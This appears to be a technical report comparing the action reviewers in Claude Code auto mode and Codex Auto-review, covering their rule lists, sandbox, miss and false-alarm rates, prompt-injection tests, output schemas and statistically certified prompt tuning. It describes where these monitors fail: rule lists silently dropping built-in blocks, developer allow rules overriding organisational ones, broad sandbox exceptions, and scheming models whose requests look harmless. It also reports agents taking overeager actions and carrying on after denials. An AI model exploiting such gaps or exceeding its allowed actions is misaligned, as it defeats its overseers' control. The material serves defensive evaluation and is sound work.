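A custom `soft_deny` list replaces Anthropic's built-in list unless it includes the marker `"$defaults"`. If an administrator creates a list containing only a rule against database migrations outside the company's approved tool, the built-in rules against force pushes, production deployments and running downloaded code no longer apply. Anthropic shipped more than 20 block rules in March, so an edit meant to add one rule could have removed 20. Omitting the marker from a custom `hard_deny` list removes the built-in rule against sending data outside.

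This mistake is hard to spot because the file looks stricter than before. Anthropic warns about it prominently and provides a command that prints the rules in force. In recent versions, the settings screen also inserts the marker when a user adds the first rule to a blocking or exception list. A company that edits the file by hand should at least print the resulting rules, and preferably rerun a few cases that the built-in rules ought to stop.

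Another problem is that a developer's settings can override the organisation's. A developer can't delete entries from the organisation's list, but Claude Code combines entries from all sources, and `allow` overrides `soft_deny` regardless of who wrote it. If the organisation's `soft_deny` list forbids changes to production infrastructure and a developer's personal `allow` list permits them, the permission takes precedence. Anthropic acknowledges this, calling the combination "additive, not a hard policy boundary". The developer then has indirect control, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's O'Hara example. To bind its developers, the organisation has to use `hard_deny` or `permissions.deny`.

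Both problems concern policy text, which the usual proposal would leave tunable. In both cases, the template, the order of checks and the verdict format stay as Anthropic shipped them.

### What the March figures support

In the March design, the reviewer worked in two stages. The first stage answered yes or no without reasoning, under an instruction to lean towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the second stage reviewed the same material and reasoned before deciding. The two prompts were identical except for the final instruction. Anthropic measured the first stage alone and then both together.

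| Test | First stage | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage could only reduce false alarms and increase misses, because it reviewed only the actions the first stage had blocked, and the only change it could make was to allow them. Anthropic still had to measure the size of each effect. Adding the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms on real traffic, but it let through about two and a half times as many overeager actions as the first stage alone.

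The size of that second effect is uncertain because there were only 52 cases. The 17% miss rate corresponds to 9 misses, for which the exact (Clopper-Pearson) 95% confidence interval is about 8% to 30%. If the true miss rate were 8%, the probability of 9 or more misses would be about 2.5%, and if it were 30%, the probability of 9 or fewer would be about the same. If the payments company got this result for its own reviewer, it couldn't tell whether the reviewer met its 10% limit.

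The calculation also treats the 52 cases as a random sample, which they aren't. Anthropic collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so overeager actions that nobody noticed are missing. The 6.6% figure also doesn't match a whole number of cases out of 52 (three would be 5.8% and four 7.7%). Anthropic may have averaged several runs. If so, the 17% could be an average too, and the interval is only approximate. The synthetic test is large enough to give a narrower interval, roughly 4% to 7%, but it measures performance on attempts that Anthropic generated.

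In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. The engineers tried rewording the prompt to correct this, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

More information did help in a later test. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic responded mainly by giving the reviewer more context, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a project has unsaved work. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the updated reviewer caught about half of those the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. These attacks were deliberately malicious, so the 7% figure is weak evidence about the miss rate on everyday work.

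### Pushing to the main branch

A software project usually keeps its shared version on a default branch, often named "main", and pushing means uploading changes to a branch. According to the March post, auto mode blocked pushes directly to main under a group of rules against skipping review, with a default exception for pushes to the branch the agent was working on. By October, according to Anthropic's settings guide, auto mode allowed pushes to any branch of the project by default, including the default branch. Pushes to branches whose names mark them as deployment targets, such as "production", are still judged individually.

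The change came in two steps. According to Anthropic, version 2.1.203 began allowing routine pushes to the default branch, and version 2.1.211 extended the permission to other branches. Version 2.1.205 was the newest public release on 17 July 2026, so the first step came before that date and the second after it.

This changed the policy but not the structure. Deny rules still ran before the reviewer, `hard_deny` still outranked `allow`, and the customer's own settings file could have stayed exactly the same. Anthropic had shifted its focus from where changes were going to what was in them, and the new policy wasn't looser in every respect. Version 2.1.211 also extended a check on the contents of a push, such as changes that would later leak secrets, from the default branch to all branches.

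That may well be a better policy for most projects. But a company whose safety case relied on auto mode to keep unreviewed code off main lost that protection through a software update. To restore it, the company can add a rule that requires a person's approval before a push, or turn on branch protection at its code host, since the update didn't affect branch protection.

A company that includes the `"$defaults"` marker receives Anthropic's later changes, which have added many block rules but also permitted pushes to main. A company that leaves it out and copies the built-in rules into its own list keeps the wording it tested but misses the additions. Copying the March block rules might not even have preserved the old behaviour, since a newer built-in exception in `allow` can override an older rule in `soft_deny`. The safer course is to keep the marker and separately write down the few prohibitions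 that the safety case needs, in `permissions.deny` where a pattern can express them and in `hard_deny` otherwise.

Anthropic has also changed parts that its customers might have taken for fixed. In March, the reviewer ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic now uses Sonnet 5 by default and, from version 2.1.302, lets users choose another model. In many sessions, its servers now review actions as part of the agent's own model requests. If a server returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action, which is the fail-safe default that Saltzer and Schroeder recommended. The March figures come from the earlier setup, so customers running the present one can't use them as evidence.

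### Codex starts from the sandbox

Codex relies more on a boundary outside the model. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a sandbox, enforced by the operating system, that typically limits the agent to the project folder. Network access is off by default. The agent works freely inside the sandbox and has to request approval for anything beyond it. Auto-review, released in April 2026, sends those requests to a second agent instead of a person.

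OpenAI's *Auto-review* stresses that turning on automatic review changes only who answers the agent's requests for approval. The folders the agent may write to, its network access and its protected files stay the same. The reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, relevant commands and their output, and the exact request, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look up missing facts without changing anything, though it seldom does.

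*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the flow with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. OpenAI calls the snapshot illustrative, and the proportions depend on how a company sets up its sandbox.

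On these numbers, the reviewer never sees 93% of what the agent does, so the sandbox's settings matter a great deal, and users can weaken them. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python" to run outside the sandbox. Since a Python program can do almost anything, such a rule removes most of the boundary, and the reviewer's quality then makes little difference.

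OpenAI advises allowing specific commands, such as the one that runs a project's tests. If too many routine requests reach the reviewer, it recommends first adjusting the boundary, for example by adding one scratch folder, rather than teaching the reviewer to approve them. This is nearly the opposite of freezing the structure and tuning the prompt. It makes sense for narrow adjustments, because anyone can work out what access to one more folder permits, while the effect of a more lenient sentence in a prompt has to be measured.

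According to OpenAI's *Managed configuration*, Codex administrators can set defaults, which users can change during a session, and requirements, which they can't. A command rule in the requirements can forbid a command or require approval for it, but can't allow it, and when rules conflict, the strictest applies. A developer's exception therefore can't override an administrator's command rule, whereas in Claude Code it can override an organisation's `soft_deny` entry. OpenAI (2026) describes using these controls on its own staff. It requires the sandbox, lists the internet domains that Codex may and may not reach, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and logs prompts, approval decisions and command results.

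The reviewer's policy has one replaceable section, in which an organisation describes its trusted systems and its own rules. OpenAI controls the rest of the template and the required form of the verdict. The organisation's version takes precedence over any user's policy. Because the new text replaces the default text, OpenAI tells customers to copy the whole default policy before editing it. A customer who writes the section from scratch loses the default wording, much as a Claude Code customer does by omitting `"$defaults"`.

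### How well Auto-review performs

Trębacz and colleagues tested the reviewer, which ran on GPT-5.4 with low reasoning effort, on several sets of cases. It denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions and missed 9.7%. This miss rate isn't comparable to Anthropic's 17%, because OpenAI constructed its cases and Anthropic took its 52 from real sessions. No one has run both reviewers on the same set of overeager actions.

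Prompt injections are text planted in a file or web page to redirect the agent. The reviewer denied 99.3% of synthetic ones in three categories of attack, and 90.2% across all categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. The paper attributes most of the additional misses to cases that weren't serious enough to block, and says researchers often agreed with the reviewer about them.

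To check for false alarms, OpenAI tested the reviewer on requests that its staff had approved, and the reviewer approved 99.1% of them. This shows that the reviewer rarely rejects requests that people would approve. It is weaker evidence that the reviewer's decisions are right, because the test treats the staff's approvals as correct, and people can wrongly approve dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did with 86% of those they met.

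In July 2026, Trajectory Labs, commissioned by Anthropic, tested Claude Code and Codex against the same 72 prompt-injection scenarios, running each ten times. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of this gap probably comes from the agents rather than the reviewers, since an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the Claude models even with the permission checks off. In Codex's Full Access mode, which removes both the sandbox and the reviewer, 19.03% succeeded, so the two safeguards together blocked more than two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. The newer version of Auto-review that OpenAI released shortly before Anthropic published these results might score differently.

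### What each company freezes

| Part | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Which actions reach the reviewer | Anthropic fixes the sequence of checks. Users can add narrow allow rules, and administrators can add deny rules. | The sandbox decides. Users can adjust it within their administrator's requirements. |
| What the reviewer sees | Anthropic decides, though a customer's script can attach notes to the results of commands. | OpenAI decides, and includes the output of commands. |
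| How to judge a case | Fixed template | Fixed template |
| What to block or allow | Four lists. Developers can add to their organisation's entries. | One section. The organisation's version takes precedence over the user's. |
| When repeated denials stop the agent | After 3 in a row or 20 in a session, a person has to approve again. | After 3 in a row or 10 of the last 50 reviews, the agent's turn ends. |

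Both companies control the instructions for judging and let customers write the policy, so neither follows the proposal to leave the whole prompt tunable. Those instructions include the part of the prompt that most directly affects error rates. Between Anthropic's two stages, changing the final instruction and allowing room to reason cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but more than doubled misses. A customer who could edit that instruction could make the same trade without 52 labelled cases to show the increase in misses.

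OpenAI and Anthropic made opposite choices about whether the reviewer sees the output of commands. OpenAI's reviewer can use it to check where a file name or job number came from. Anthropic withheld it to keep planted instructions out of the reviewer's view, and accepted that the reviewer sometimes couldn't distinguish a job number the agent had looked up from one it had made up. Leaving the output out did better in Anthropic's own comparison, but that result applies to its model, its template and its test cases. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues' critic gave mixed results with a fuller record, so a builder would have to test both arrangements.

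The stopping rules look alike but behave differently in long sessions. Claude Code's limit of 20 counts every denial in the session. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, false alarms alone would reach that limit after about 5,000 reviews. Codex counts only denials in the last 50 reviews, which would contain an average of half a denial at the snapshot's denial rate of about 1%. A burst of denials can therefore trigger its rule, but scattered ones don't add up over the session. Anthropic doesn't let customers change its thresholds. In March, reaching the limit also ended unattended sessions, but Claude Code now denies the action and lets the session continue.

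Anthropic says that auto mode reduces risk but doesn't eliminate it, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. OpenAI says that Auto-review can make mistakes, especially in unusual or adversarial situations, and Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled it. They also say that Auto-review is not a protection against scheming, in which a model strategically hides its aims, because such a model's requests might look harmless. They call for other methods alongside it to address that risk, including monitoring the agent's reasoning.

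## What a fixed output format holds constant

OpenAI and Anthropic both fix the format of their reviewers' answers, but this does little to keep the verdicts consistent over time, because reviewers can come to use the same word for different cases.

### What software can rely on

OpenAI added a model reviewer to its open-source Codex repository in March 2026, in a change titled *Add guardian approval MVP*. The reviewer had to answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read, with four fields:

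| Field | Permitted content | What the software did with it |
|---|---|---|
| `risk_level` | low, medium or high | Displayed it |
| `risk_score` | A whole number from 0 to 100 | Approved the action if the score was below 80, and otherwise denied it |
| `rationale` | Free text | Displayed it |
| `evidence` | A list of messages, with a note on why each one matters | Left it out of the decision |

The prompt described this format, and the software also supplied it as a schema to enforce. Constrained decoding is a common way to enforce a schema. Before a model writes each token, the software rules out any that would break the format. According to a comment in the code, engineers should keep the prompt and the schema aligned. If the prompt listed four risk levels and the schema allowed three, the model could never give the fourth.

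An enforced schema ensures that a complete answer has every required field and only permitted values. An answer can still be cut off or fail to arrive, and its fields can contradict each other. The March code compared only the score with 80, so an answer of "high" with a score of 42 would have led to approval. Builders can avoid this by having the software act on a single field or reject contradictory combinations.

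### What the values mean

The March software denied actions at a score of 80, but the prompt didn't explain what deserved an 80, so the model had to work out the scale. A later edit, *prompt changes to guardian*, instructed the model to give 80 or above to actions that would clearly cause major destruction or leak sensitive data, and to mark some user-approved actions as low or medium risk. The edit left the schema's wording unchanged.

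Research prompts can have similar gaps. One in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) uses a whole-number scale from 0 to 10, where 0 means no match, 10 means full satisfaction and everything between means partial satisfaction, so the definition doesn't distinguish a 4 from a 6. Worked examples can also shape a scale, as in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026), where the prompts' instructions and examples imply whether a judge should answer in whole numbers or to two decimal places.

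The meaning of a value therefore depends on the policy text, the examples and the model, and freezing the schema doesn't hold any of them constant. The payments company should write a definition for each value and put it through the same approval procedure as the schema. For example, it might define "high" to mean that the bank details differ from the supplier's record and nobody has confirmed the change by telephone.

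### How many levels to allow

A separate level is worth having if software or a person will treat it differently. The payment software treats "low" and "medium" alike, so that distinction only helps people who read the logs.

Codex's format soon changed. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI*, an April 2026 article by Vaughan on an independent blog, lists the fields in each review record: the outcome, the risk level, the user's authorisation and the rationale. The new format drops the score, adds "critical" as a fourth risk level and rates authorisation separately.

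OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains how the two ratings combine. The reviewer can approve low-risk actions, and it can approve high-risk ones if the user's authorisation is strong enough. Vaughan (2026) gives the rule for all four levels in *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals*.

| Risk level | Treatment |
|---|---|
| Low or medium | May proceed when the policy allows it |
| High | Needs sufficient authorisation and no matching deny rule |
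| Critical | Always denied |

Rating authorisation separately makes mistakes easier to diagnose. Under the reviewer's March prompt, an explicit request from the user "materially lowers risk", so a dangerous action the user had requested could get the same score as a fairly harmless one nobody had requested. With two fields, an investigator can see whether the reviewer overlooked the danger or wrongly inferred the user's consent. The second error accounted for most of the misses Anthropic examined in its own reviewer.

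The advantage of a numerical score is that operators can trade false alarms against misses by moving a threshold, without editing the prompt. But this also makes the threshold easy to loosen, so it needs a limit. A scale with 101 values may also suggest more precision than the reviewer has. The newer Mistral model, for example, gave 93% of research proposals the same score.

### Whether the reason comes first

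A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so a reason can help it reach the verdict only if the reason comes first. The March Codex prompt listed the risk level and score before the rationale. The prompts in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) also request the verdict first and the rationale last. This order probably does less harm when the model reasons before it starts its answer, as Codex's reviewer does.

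Researchers reported in 2024 that models became less accurate when they had to produce structured output. *The Format Tax* (2026) found the same for most of the combinations of open-weight model, task and format it tested, with or without constrained decoding. Recent closed models appear to have overcome the problem. The other models regained most of the lost accuracy when they could reason freely first, either through extended thinking or by answering in prose and then converting the answer in a second pass.

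*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) traces the performance loss to making a model write in the required format before it has finished reasoning. It tested mathematical tasks with several output setups, from a plain request for JSON to forced function calling, in which the model can answer only by filling in a tool's fields. Performance recovered in every setup that let the model reason freely first. Weaker models lost a lot of performance, in some cases because they ran out of tokens, but models with spare capacity lost none.

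A fixed output format poses the greatest risk to small models. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that for a model with fewer than 3 billion parameters, following the schema can be a substantial part of the task. The paper presents a wrong answer in a valid format, which software would accept, as the most worrying outcome.

The studies disagree about whether constrained decoding itself does harm. *The Format Tax* argues that ruling out tokens pushes a model away from what it would have written otherwise. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) replies that when the prompt already asks for the enforced format, the method removes only invalid answers. In its experiments, constrained decoding consistently did better than unconstrained decoding with matched prompts and formats. But it too found that reasoning inside JSON can do worse than reasoning freely, so both studies support letting the model reason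 first and then enforcing the format on its verdict.

Most of this evidence concerns solving problems rather than judging. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested judges by telling them to leave out the explanation they had been giving before each verdict. On the easier of two sets of cases, this generally made judges, including many strong ones, less consistent. On the harder set, weaker judges often got much worse, while a few of the best held steady or improved slightly.

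Those tests measured consistency, and a reviewer can be consistently too lenient. Anthropic's second stage reasoned before deciding and let through more overeager actions than the first stage alone, though it also had a different final instruction. The payments company should therefore test both orders, verdict first and explanation first, on its own test set. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* has a suitable design, in which one version of the prompt changes only this order. The company should also check the schema the model receives, because some software sorts JSON fields alphabetically and would undo the intended order.

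### Whether "cannot tell" is a permitted answer

A reviewer that can only answer "allow" or "stop" has to guess when evidence is missing. In March, Codex's prompt instructed the reviewer to be more cautious when context was missing, so a high score could mean either a known danger or too little information. The April record allows "unknown" for the user's authorisation, but not for the risk.

The payments company could add "cannot tell" as a third decision and send those cases to the finance department. If the reviewer used it for 3% of requests, the department would get up to 60 more payments a day. The company would have to decide in advance how to count these answers. If they counted as neither a stop nor an allow, someone could lower both error rates by encouraging the reviewer to abstain. The company should report the abstention rate alongside the two error rates.

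Software can make some of these decisions before the model runs. If the supplier's record is missing, the payment software can send the request to a person without asking the reviewer.

### When the answer does not parse

The March Codex code followed the fail-safe default, denying the action if the answer was malformed or the review failed or took longer than 90 seconds. It recorded each of these denials as "high" risk with a score of 100, so anyone counting high-risk actions would also have counted technical faults.

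Parsing failures can be common. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), two judges wrote their verdicts as plain text, and about 24% of one judge's answers couldn't be parsed, compared with almost none of the other's. The paper attributes these failures to a fault in text generation, and warns that any judge whose answers can reach the length limit may have parsing errors. It recommends a schema that puts the explanation before the verdict, and abandons a repeat run if more than 1% of the answers fail to parse.

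If the payments reviewer had a 24% failure rate, spread evenly over good and bad requests, its recorded miss rate would fall from 10% to 7.6%, because the software would stop some of the bad payments that the reviewer would have allowed. The false-alarm rate would rise from 5% to about 28%, and the company would stop around 550 good payments a day instead of 99. If it looked only at misses, it would think the reviewer had improved.

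Failures therefore need their own field. Mozilla.ai's documentation for *gpt oss safeguard* describes a check that blocks the content and sets a `parse_failure` flag when no verdict parses. OpenAI's Codex now reports timeouts separately from denials and tells the agent that a timeout alone doesn't prove an action is unsafe.

It is reasonable for the parser to tolerate some text around the JSON. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026), models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably included the requested JSON in their answers, but only a few consistently returned nothing else. Codex's March parser handled surrounding prose by taking everything from the first opening brace to the last closing one. If an answer contained two separate JSON objects, parsing failed and the software denied the action.

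*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judge models, sensibly limits how much its parser interprets. The parser accepts "Response A" for "A" but never infers a verdict from free text, which would amount to a second judgment. The benchmark also reports strict format compliance separately from the share of usable verdicts. Compliance might fall before that share does, which would give operators an early warning.

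### When the tone can vary

Tone is safe to vary when another component has already made the decision and no later step reads the prose. *Persona-as-Configuration* (Larsen, Santilli and colleagues, 2026) describes a flood-warning system for farmland that comes close to this arrangement. A detector on a vehicle classifies each location as dry, partly wet or flooded and writes the result to a JSON log. A language model, GPT-5-mini, then turns the log into reports for six kinds of reader, using a separate prompt template for each. The model can read the log but can't write to it.

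From the same batch of 25 sensor records, the farmer's report warned against driving to nearby fields, and the farm manager's report recommended new routes. The classifications stayed the same because only the template changed. The company could do the same by having the reviewer return its verdict and a second model write the explanation. If one prompt controls both the verdict and the explanation, an instruction to sound friendlier might also change some verdicts.

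Prose generated from a fixed log can still be inaccurate. The insurer's report predicted the total loss of ground-floor contents, which Larsen and colleagues acknowledge goes beyond the data. The government's report made a regional coordinator responsible for follow-up, though none of the log fields the paper lists contains such an assignment. Template writers can vary the tone, but they still need to check the facts. Larsen and colleagues suggest making the model name the source field for each figure but haven't built this. Four researchers rated the design favourably, but no farmer or insurer has tested the reports.

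Codex's rationale used to be closer to this kind of prose. In March, a denied agent received a standard rejection message, while the rationale went into a separate warning. OpenAI later added the rationale to the rejection message, according to Vaughan. Trębacz and colleagues found that the agent often carries on after a denial, so a change in the rationale's wording could affect what it does next even if the verdict stays the same.

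The later step can also be a person. When finance staff read the reviewer's reason before deciding on a payment above 10,000 dollars, a reassuring tone might influence them, so the company should keep the wording plain.

### Changing the schema without losing the records

A schema should change when it groups cases that need different treatment, or when it cannot record something the operators need to know. Codex's format has changed several times, though the product is young. In late 2025, *codex-protocol 0.63.0* defined an assessment as a description followed by one of three risk levels. The March format added the score and the evidence, and the April format dropped the score and added the risk level "critical". Vaughan notes that OpenAI marked the April fields as unstable, and advises companies to expect further changes.

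Adding an optional field usually causes little trouble, because older software can ignore it. Adding a new value to an existing field is riskier. If the payments reviewer starts to return "critical" and the software sends only payments rated "high" to the finance department, the most dangerous payments could skip the human check. Software should treat any value it doesn't recognise as "stop", and the company should update the software before it updates the reviewer.

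Each record should include the schema and definitions versions, along with the prompt and model that produced it. The definitions need their own version number because they can change while the schema stays the same. Larsen and colleagues keep each report with its source record and the version-controlled template, and suggest adding a fingerprint of the template's text. When a term's meaning changes, the term should also get a new name, because keeping the old one makes old records misleading.

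To compare records across a change, the company can merge the new values back into the old ones, counting "critical" as "high". It can't split the old values into the new ones, because old records don't show which "high" cases would have been "critical". Even after merging, the records may not be comparable. Suppose the old version rates 100 of the 500 cases in the anchor set as high, and the new version rates 70 as high and 20 as critical. The merged total is 90, so adding a level has also moved some cases out of the top group. The company can learn this only by running both versions on the same cases before it retires the old one. If it also keeps the original requests, it can rerun a sample of them under later schemas.

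## Tuning a reviewer's prompt within a fixed miss rate

The payments company lets its staff edit the wording and worked examples in the reviewer's prompt as long as the miss rate stays at or below 10%. Staff can check each new prompt by running it on known bad payments and counting the misses, but a small test can pass a prompt that exceeds the limit. A prompt with a true miss rate of 15% has a 22% chance of missing five or fewer bad payments in a test of 50, and so can appear to meet the limit. The more prompts the staff try, the more likely it is that one over the limit passes by luck.

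Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, treat this kind of tuning as a constrained problem:

maximise U(p) subject to R(p) ≤ α

Here p is a prompt, U(p) is the share of harmless requests the reviewer lets through when using it (one minus the false-alarm rate), R(p) is the reviewer's miss rate with that prompt, and α is the limit on the miss rate. Both rates refer to future requests, so nobody can observe them directly. The method therefore accepts a prompt only if one whose miss rate exceeds α would rarely do as well in testing.

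The staff may change p, but α stays frozen. Jawad and colleagues tried miss-rate limits of 10%, 20% and 30% to see how much harmless traffic would be wrongly flagged under each. If a company did the same and then adopted whichever limit its prompts could meet, the limit would no longer constrain the prompts.

### Why average accuracy is a poor target

Most automatic prompt optimisers look for the prompt with the highest average score. In the payments example, the reviewer makes 101 errors on 2,000 requests (99 false alarms and 2 misses), for an accuracy of just under 95%. A reviewer that allowed everything would make only 20 errors and score 99%. Using a test set with equal numbers of good and bad payments prevents this, but a missed fraud still counts the same as a delayed invoice.

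*GEPA* (2025) describes an optimiser of the same name, in which a language model uses records of failures to rewrite the prompt. Jawad and colleagues used it to tune the prompt of a reviewer, OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini, on BIPIA, a set of texts, some of which contain prompt injections. GEPA raised the share of harmless texts let through from 93% to 95%, while the miss rate rose from 38% to 40%. The test had almost as many attacks as harmless texts, so average accuracy stayed at about 77.5%. Chance could explain changes this small, but maximising accuracy gives no reason to choose one prompt over the other.

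More often, optimising without a constraint reduced misses. The study ran three such optimisers (GEPA, ProTeGi and MIPROv2) with two reviewer models on two datasets. The miss rate fell in 10 of the 12 cases, stayed the same in one and rose in one. With gpt-4o-mini on BIPIA, GEPA cut the miss rate from 60% to 33% and still let through 90% of harmless texts. But nobody set the final miss rate, and only one of the 12 prompts had a miss rate of 10% or less on the test.

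An optimiser can also take limits into account while it searches. *CAPO* (Dong, Pryzant and colleagues, 2026) gives each limit a weight, which rises while the leading prompts break that limit and falls when they have room to spare. Dong and colleagues tested this on customer-service agents, with limits on requests for human help, excess tool calls and prompt length. CAPO met every limit in all six settings, and GEPA did so in one. However, CAPO checks only whether the average results on the test tasks fall within the limits, which Dong and colleagues call empirical feasibility and not a guarantee. In one setting, its score for excess tool use was 104.9 against a limit of 105. A company could use such a search to find promising prompts, but would still need a separate test with some margin for error.

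### Certifying one prompt

Suppose a reviewer misses k of n attacks. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which statisticians have used since 1934, is the miss rate r at which a result this good would be fairly unlikely:

P(k or fewer misses in n attacks, if the miss rate is r) = 0.10

If r is at or below the limit, the prompt passes. A prompt whose true miss rate is above the limit has less than a 10% chance of passing. The chance that a passing prompt is within the limit also depends on how good the candidates were to begin with, so it isn't necessarily 90%.

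The calculation is simplest when the reviewer catches every attack. A prompt with a miss rate of exactly α catches all n attacks with probability (1 − α)ⁿ, so the test needs enough attacks to bring that probability down to 0.10. The company needs 22 attacks for a 10% limit, since 0.9²¹ is 0.109 and 0.9²² is 0.098, and 230 for a 1% limit.

A test this small rejects many good prompts. A prompt with a true miss rate of 5% has only a 32% chance of catching all 22 attacks. With 91 attacks, a prompt can miss up to five and still pass a 10% limit, which raises the same prompt's chance of passing to 70%. A prompt with a true miss rate of 10% will usually fail a 10% limit however large the test is, so the staff need to aim well below 10%.

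The cases also have to include bad payments that the reviewer let through, which the company can find through audits or supplier complaints. The formula assumes that cases are independent, but twenty invoices from one fraudster may all be caught or all be missed, so they provide less evidence than twenty unrelated frauds. Syed and Yasaei (2026), in *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms*, had this problem because their 5,037 heart-rhythm alarms came from only 2,260 recordings. Their check for this dependence didn't change which rules passed, but they don't present the check as a second guarantee.

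### Choosing the best of twenty

The simpler of the two procedures that Jawad and colleagues propose is CPS, short for certified prompt search. It divides the labelled cases into a training set, a held-out set for certification and a final test set, and then works in three steps:

1. It draws 20 random samples from the training set and runs GEPA on each one, which produces 20 prompts.
2. It runs all 20 prompts on the held-out attacks and calculates a Clopper–Pearson bound for each.
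3. Among the prompts whose bound is within the limit, it picks the one that lets through the most harmless held-out cases. If no prompt passes, it returns nothing.

The bound in step 2 has to be stricter than it would be for a single prompt. If each of 20 prompts over the miss-rate limit had a 10% chance of passing, and their results were independent, the chance that at least one passed would be 88%. CPS would also tend to choose such a prompt, because lenient prompts let through more harmless traffic. CPS therefore divides the permitted chance of error by the number of prompts (the Bonferroni correction). Each prompt over the limit then has at most a 0.10/20, or 0.5%, chance of passing, so the chance that any of them passes is at most 10%, even when the results aren't independent.

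The correction more than doubles the number of attacks required when there are no misses:

| Misses in the test | One prompt, 10% limit | 20 prompts, 10% limit | One prompt, 1% limit | 20 prompts, 1% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22 | 51 | 230 | 528 |
| 1 | 38 | 72 | 388 | 740 |
| 2 | 52 | 90 | 531 | 924 |
| 5 | 91 | 137 | 926 | 1,411 |

If the payments company could find every bad request, it could collect 51 cases in three days but would need nearly four weeks to collect 528.

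Testing many more candidates can make it less likely that any will pass. Syed and Yasaei used the same bound and correction to choose rules for silencing false alarms in intensive care. With 885 candidate rules, only 1 of 15 runs produced a rule that passed a 5% limit. When they first used separate data to choose which candidates to test, 8 of the 15 runs produced one.

Their limit applied to a different rate, the share of silenced alarms that were genuine. The equivalent for payments would be the share of allowed payments that are bad. A limit on that rate would protect very little. A reviewer that allowed all 2,000 requests would meet a 1% limit, because only 20 are bad. The company should therefore freeze the definition of the miss rate as well as its limit.

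*Learn then Test* (2021), which supplies the statistical method behind CPS, shows how to avoid most of the correction. The company orders its prompts before looking at the held-out cases, tests each one at the full 10% chance of error, and stops at the first failure. The first prompt then needs only 22 attacks without a miss to pass. A sensible order would run from the strictest prompt to the most lenient, judged on the training set. However, one early failure rules out every prompt after it.

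CPS also gives a guarantee about harmless traffic, but it is much looser. BIPIA had 897 harmless held-out cases. With that many cases, 20 prompts and another 10% chance of error, CPS guarantees only that the share of harmless traffic the chosen prompt lets through is within about 12 percentage points of the share for the best prompt that passed. The company can be fairly confident that its choice is safe enough, but less confident that no other safe prompt would let through more harmless traffic.

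### Why ordinary reuse of the test set voids the guarantee

CPS writes all its prompts before it reads the held-out cases. Suppose instead that an engineer sees which three bad invoices the reviewer missed, adds a rule to the prompt to catch invoices like them, and runs the same test again. The rule may catch only those three. The new prompt would then get a perfect score even though its miss rate on future payments hadn't changed.

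Dividing the chance of error by the number of prompts tried doesn't fix this. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues explain in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) that such corrections work when the candidates are independent of the test cases. Once earlier results influence the next prompt, that prompt depends on the same test cases used to evaluate it.

Prompt optimisers seem to memorise cases when they can. In *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026), GEPA tuned a coding agent's prompt on one set of tasks and then on another. The prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then to 195, and much of the added text was lessons from individual tasks. Some details appeared to come directly from the first set, which fits the study's finding that tuning on those tasks hurt performance on later ones.

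One remedy is to reveal less about each test. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) proposes a protected test set that answers only yes or no. These answers still reveal something, but Dwork and colleagues show how to correct for this by counting the possible sequences of answers. If the staff test 20 prompts in turn and let each answer influence the next prompt, there is one possible first prompt, two possible second prompts, four possible third prompts and so on, or about a million in total. For a 10% limit on the miss rate, correcting for all of them raises the required number of attacks without a miss from 51 to 154.

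If the staff agree to stop at the first pass, 51 attacks are enough again, because every earlier answer must have been "fail" and so there is only one possible sequence of up to 20 prompts. However, they can't then look for a more permissive prompt on the same cases. Either way, whoever controls the test set must tell the tuner only whether each prompt passed or failed.

### Feeding limited results back into the search

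The second procedure, CRISP, uses test results to guide its search. It starts from one prompt and makes up to two rewrites per round. One rewrite starts from the passing prompt that lets through the most harmless training cases and is meant to be more permissive. The other starts from the failing prompt that misses the fewest training attacks and is meant to be stricter. The rewriting model receives up to three errors to correct and three correct decisions to preserve, all from the training set.

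CRISP tests each new prompt through a mechanism called Guess and Check, from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). It begins by calculating a bound on the miss rate from the training attacks. If that bound is over the limit, CRISP rejects the prompt without using the held-out attacks. Otherwise it calculates the same bound on the held-out attacks, and what it reveals depends on the result:

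- If the held-out bound is lower than the training bound, CRISP releases the training bound. The search learns only that the check succeeded.
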